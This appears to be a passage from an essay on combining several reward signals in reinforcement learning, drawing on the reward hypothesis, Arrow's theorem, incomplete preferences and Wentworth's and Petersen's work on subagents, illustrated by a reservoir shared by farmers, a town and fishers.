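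*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, 2022) considers multi-objective, constrained and risk-sensitive goals. It adds an axiom about sequences of events to the axioms of expected utility and shows when a single reward can represent someone's preferences. A single reward is enough for a group whose preferences satisfy these axioms. Whether a group's preferences should satisfy them is an open question, which brings the argument back to Harsanyi's premises.

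They also report a proof by Miura that lists of rewards can express strictly more than single rewards. In Miura's setup, a designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose a reservoir policy is acceptable if it gives the town at least 4. A floor on the town's reward expresses this directly. A single reward would have to make every acceptable policy optimal and no others. Q is acceptable, and so is a lottery with 3/8 Q and 5/8 P, so both would have to be optimal. But if they tie, P must tie with them and be optimal too, although it is unacceptable because it gives the town only 1.

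Some of the dispute is about biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to different kinds of error, and that artificial agents with several competing "selves" do better than single-reward agents in changing environments. These findings may be reasons to build a learner with several rewards, but they don't help decide how much harvest the farmers should give up for the town.

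*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the main approaches to handling several rewards still search for the policy that is best under a single score built from those rewards. The worst-off rule also uses a single score, though not a weighted sum.

### Voting on the plans

A vote over the finished policies has its own impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can do all of the following for every combination of individual rankings:

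- produce a complete and transitive group ranking;
- rank one option above another whenever every voter does;
- rank any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two;
- prevent any one voter from dictating the group's ranking.

Majority votes between pairs of reservoir plans are not transitive, because R beats S and S beats P, but R only ties with P. If P gave the fishers 4.1 instead of 4, P would beat R, and the votes would form a cycle in which every plan loses to another. The stakeholders would need a further rule to break the cycle, and that rule would decide the outcome. The Borda count produces a ranking, but it breaks Arrow's condition about pairs, which is why adding T could change the winner.

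Arrow's theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises that a vote will reveal what the group really wants. But it doesn't justify choosing earlier, because a vote on weights before training would also have three or more options, and the voters would know less about what each one would give them. Weighted sums avoid the theorem only because they use comparisons between people's gains, which somebody has to supply.

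The stakeholders also need less than Arrow's theorem requires, because they want one plan, not a complete ranking. Picking one plan out of a thousand settles at most 999 of the 499,500 pairwise comparisons, or 0.2%. People can therefore agree on R without agreeing on whether Q is better than S. False votes are still a problem, because they affect single choices too.

### Leaving some plans unranked

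Harsanyi and Arrow both assume that the group can rank every pair of options. Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a council can't say whether plan R or plan S is better. If the plans were equally good, raising the fishers' return under S from 8 to 8.1 would make S better. If the council still can't say which is better after that change, it did not regard the plans as equal. Ruth Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

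Refusing to rank objectives is not necessarily irrational. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. Peter Eckersley similarly argued in 2018 that impossibility theorems in ethics count against giving a powerful AI system one complete objective, and he proposed partial orders instead. On this view, the designers who keep harvest and drinking water separate have not postponed a calculation, because there may be no correct exchange rate to calculate.

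The main objection is that incomplete preferences leave agents worse off. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models such preferences as a committee that changes course only if every member agrees. No series of changes can bring this committee back to where it started at a loss, because no member accepts a loss. Stakeholders who rely on dominance alone behave like this committee. Without lotteries, they would leave T for S, but they would keep P, Q, R or S forever if they started there, so whoever picked the first plan would have made the decision for them.

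*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the committee also misses possible gains. Its example is about pizza toppings, but it also applies to the reservoir. Suppose the default plan is T in half of all years and P in the other half. The only alternative in a T year is P, and the only alternative in a P year is S. The town vetoes the switch from T to P, and the farmers veto the switch from P to S. If they agreed in advance to allow both switches, everyone's average return would rise by 0.5.

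| Switches allowed | Farmers | Town | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Both | 6.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Only T to P | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Only P to S | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The agreement may need some randomness. If T is the default in three quarters of all years, the members can allow the switch from T in only a third of those years, chosen at random. The dam then runs P as often as before, and the only change is that S replaces T in a quarter of all years.

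Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members have reason to keep making such agreements until the committee acts as if it were maximising one utility function. If they are right, deferral would only postpone the aggregation, because the stakeholders would bargain their way to a single ranking. But they acknowledge weaknesses in the argument, which assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they vote on a switch, and that they agree about how likely each offer is.

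*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) rejects the conclusion. Its agent compares complete plans for everything that may happen and avoids any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences. Petersen proves that this is enough to prevent sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. In the table, the committee has to rule out "neither", because "both" is better for everyone, but it does not have to rank the other three options.

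Petersen's rule also requires the agent to remember the options it has turned down. Suppose the stakeholders choose P over S one year. The next year only P and T are available, and they choose T, which P does not dominate. T is worse for everyone than S, so they would have ruled it out if they had kept S on record. When unforeseen options appear, keeping this record can force some further rankings, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. The missed gains are therefore a good reason to compare whole plans in advance, but not to rank every pair.

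### What people gain by waiting

Even if every final choice were made by a weighted sum, the timing would matter, because people know more after training. If the other weights are 1, raising the town's weight from 1.1 to 1.2 changes the selection from P to Q, which cuts the farmers' return from 10 to 1. The farmers can object to that cut if they see the returns, but before training they would see only two weights that look almost the same.

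After seeing the returns, stakeholders still need a rule or a discussion to choose among the policies, and both take time. Kim and colleagues object that a Pareto front does not correspond to any particular notion of welfare and leaves decision-makers without clear guidance on the trade-offs.

Keeping rewards separate also preserves information, because a designer can add them up at any time but usually cannot recover them from the sum. For example, P's total of 15 could have come from returns of (5, 5, 5) instead, and someone who has only the total cannot tell which returns produced it. *LEMUR* avoids this loss by learning a separate reward model from each stream of feedback.

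Choosing later can also shift the decision from the engineers to the people affected, but never completely, because the engineers still decide whose returns to measure and which policies to offer.

Stakeholders have no joint decision to postpone when one person's choice doesn't change what another can get. For example, if each household has its own water tank and irrigation controller, each can choose its own trade-off between a green garden and a full tank. But if the controllers draw on the same lake in a dry week, one household's choice affects how much water the others can get, so they have a joint decision to make even if the software offers personal settings.

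### When deferral changes something

How much the stakeholders decide depends on which policies they can choose from. If the engineers keep only policies that are best for some set of weights, choosing between P, Q and S amounts to choosing weights, and the sceptic is right. A complete set of options for the reservoir also includes R, and lotteries if people accept them. The engineers should also archive rejected plans such as T, in case someone later notices the village by the wetland.

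Someone also needs to be responsible for choosing, and the people affected should know who it is. If no one is responsible, the default plan stays in place, as it does with the committee whose members all have a veto, so the engineer who set the default has chosen for everyone.

Whoever chooses should record the reasons and the rejected alternatives. Otherwise a later operator may think R was a mistake and replace it with the lottery that gives everyone a higher average.

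The last condition is that the stakeholders can revise their choice. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an operator with a stored set of policies can switch as soon as preferences change, without retraining. That helps only if the set contains a suitable policy, so the stakeholders also need fixed review dates and money to train new policies.

The lake must also be able to recover. Skalse and Abate call this kind of requirement modal, because it concerns what the system could still do rather than what it does. They show that a designer can write an ordinary reward for one in any single known environment, but no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal requirement in all environments. At the dam, it is simpler to rule out any plan that could leave the lake too low to refill before the next review.
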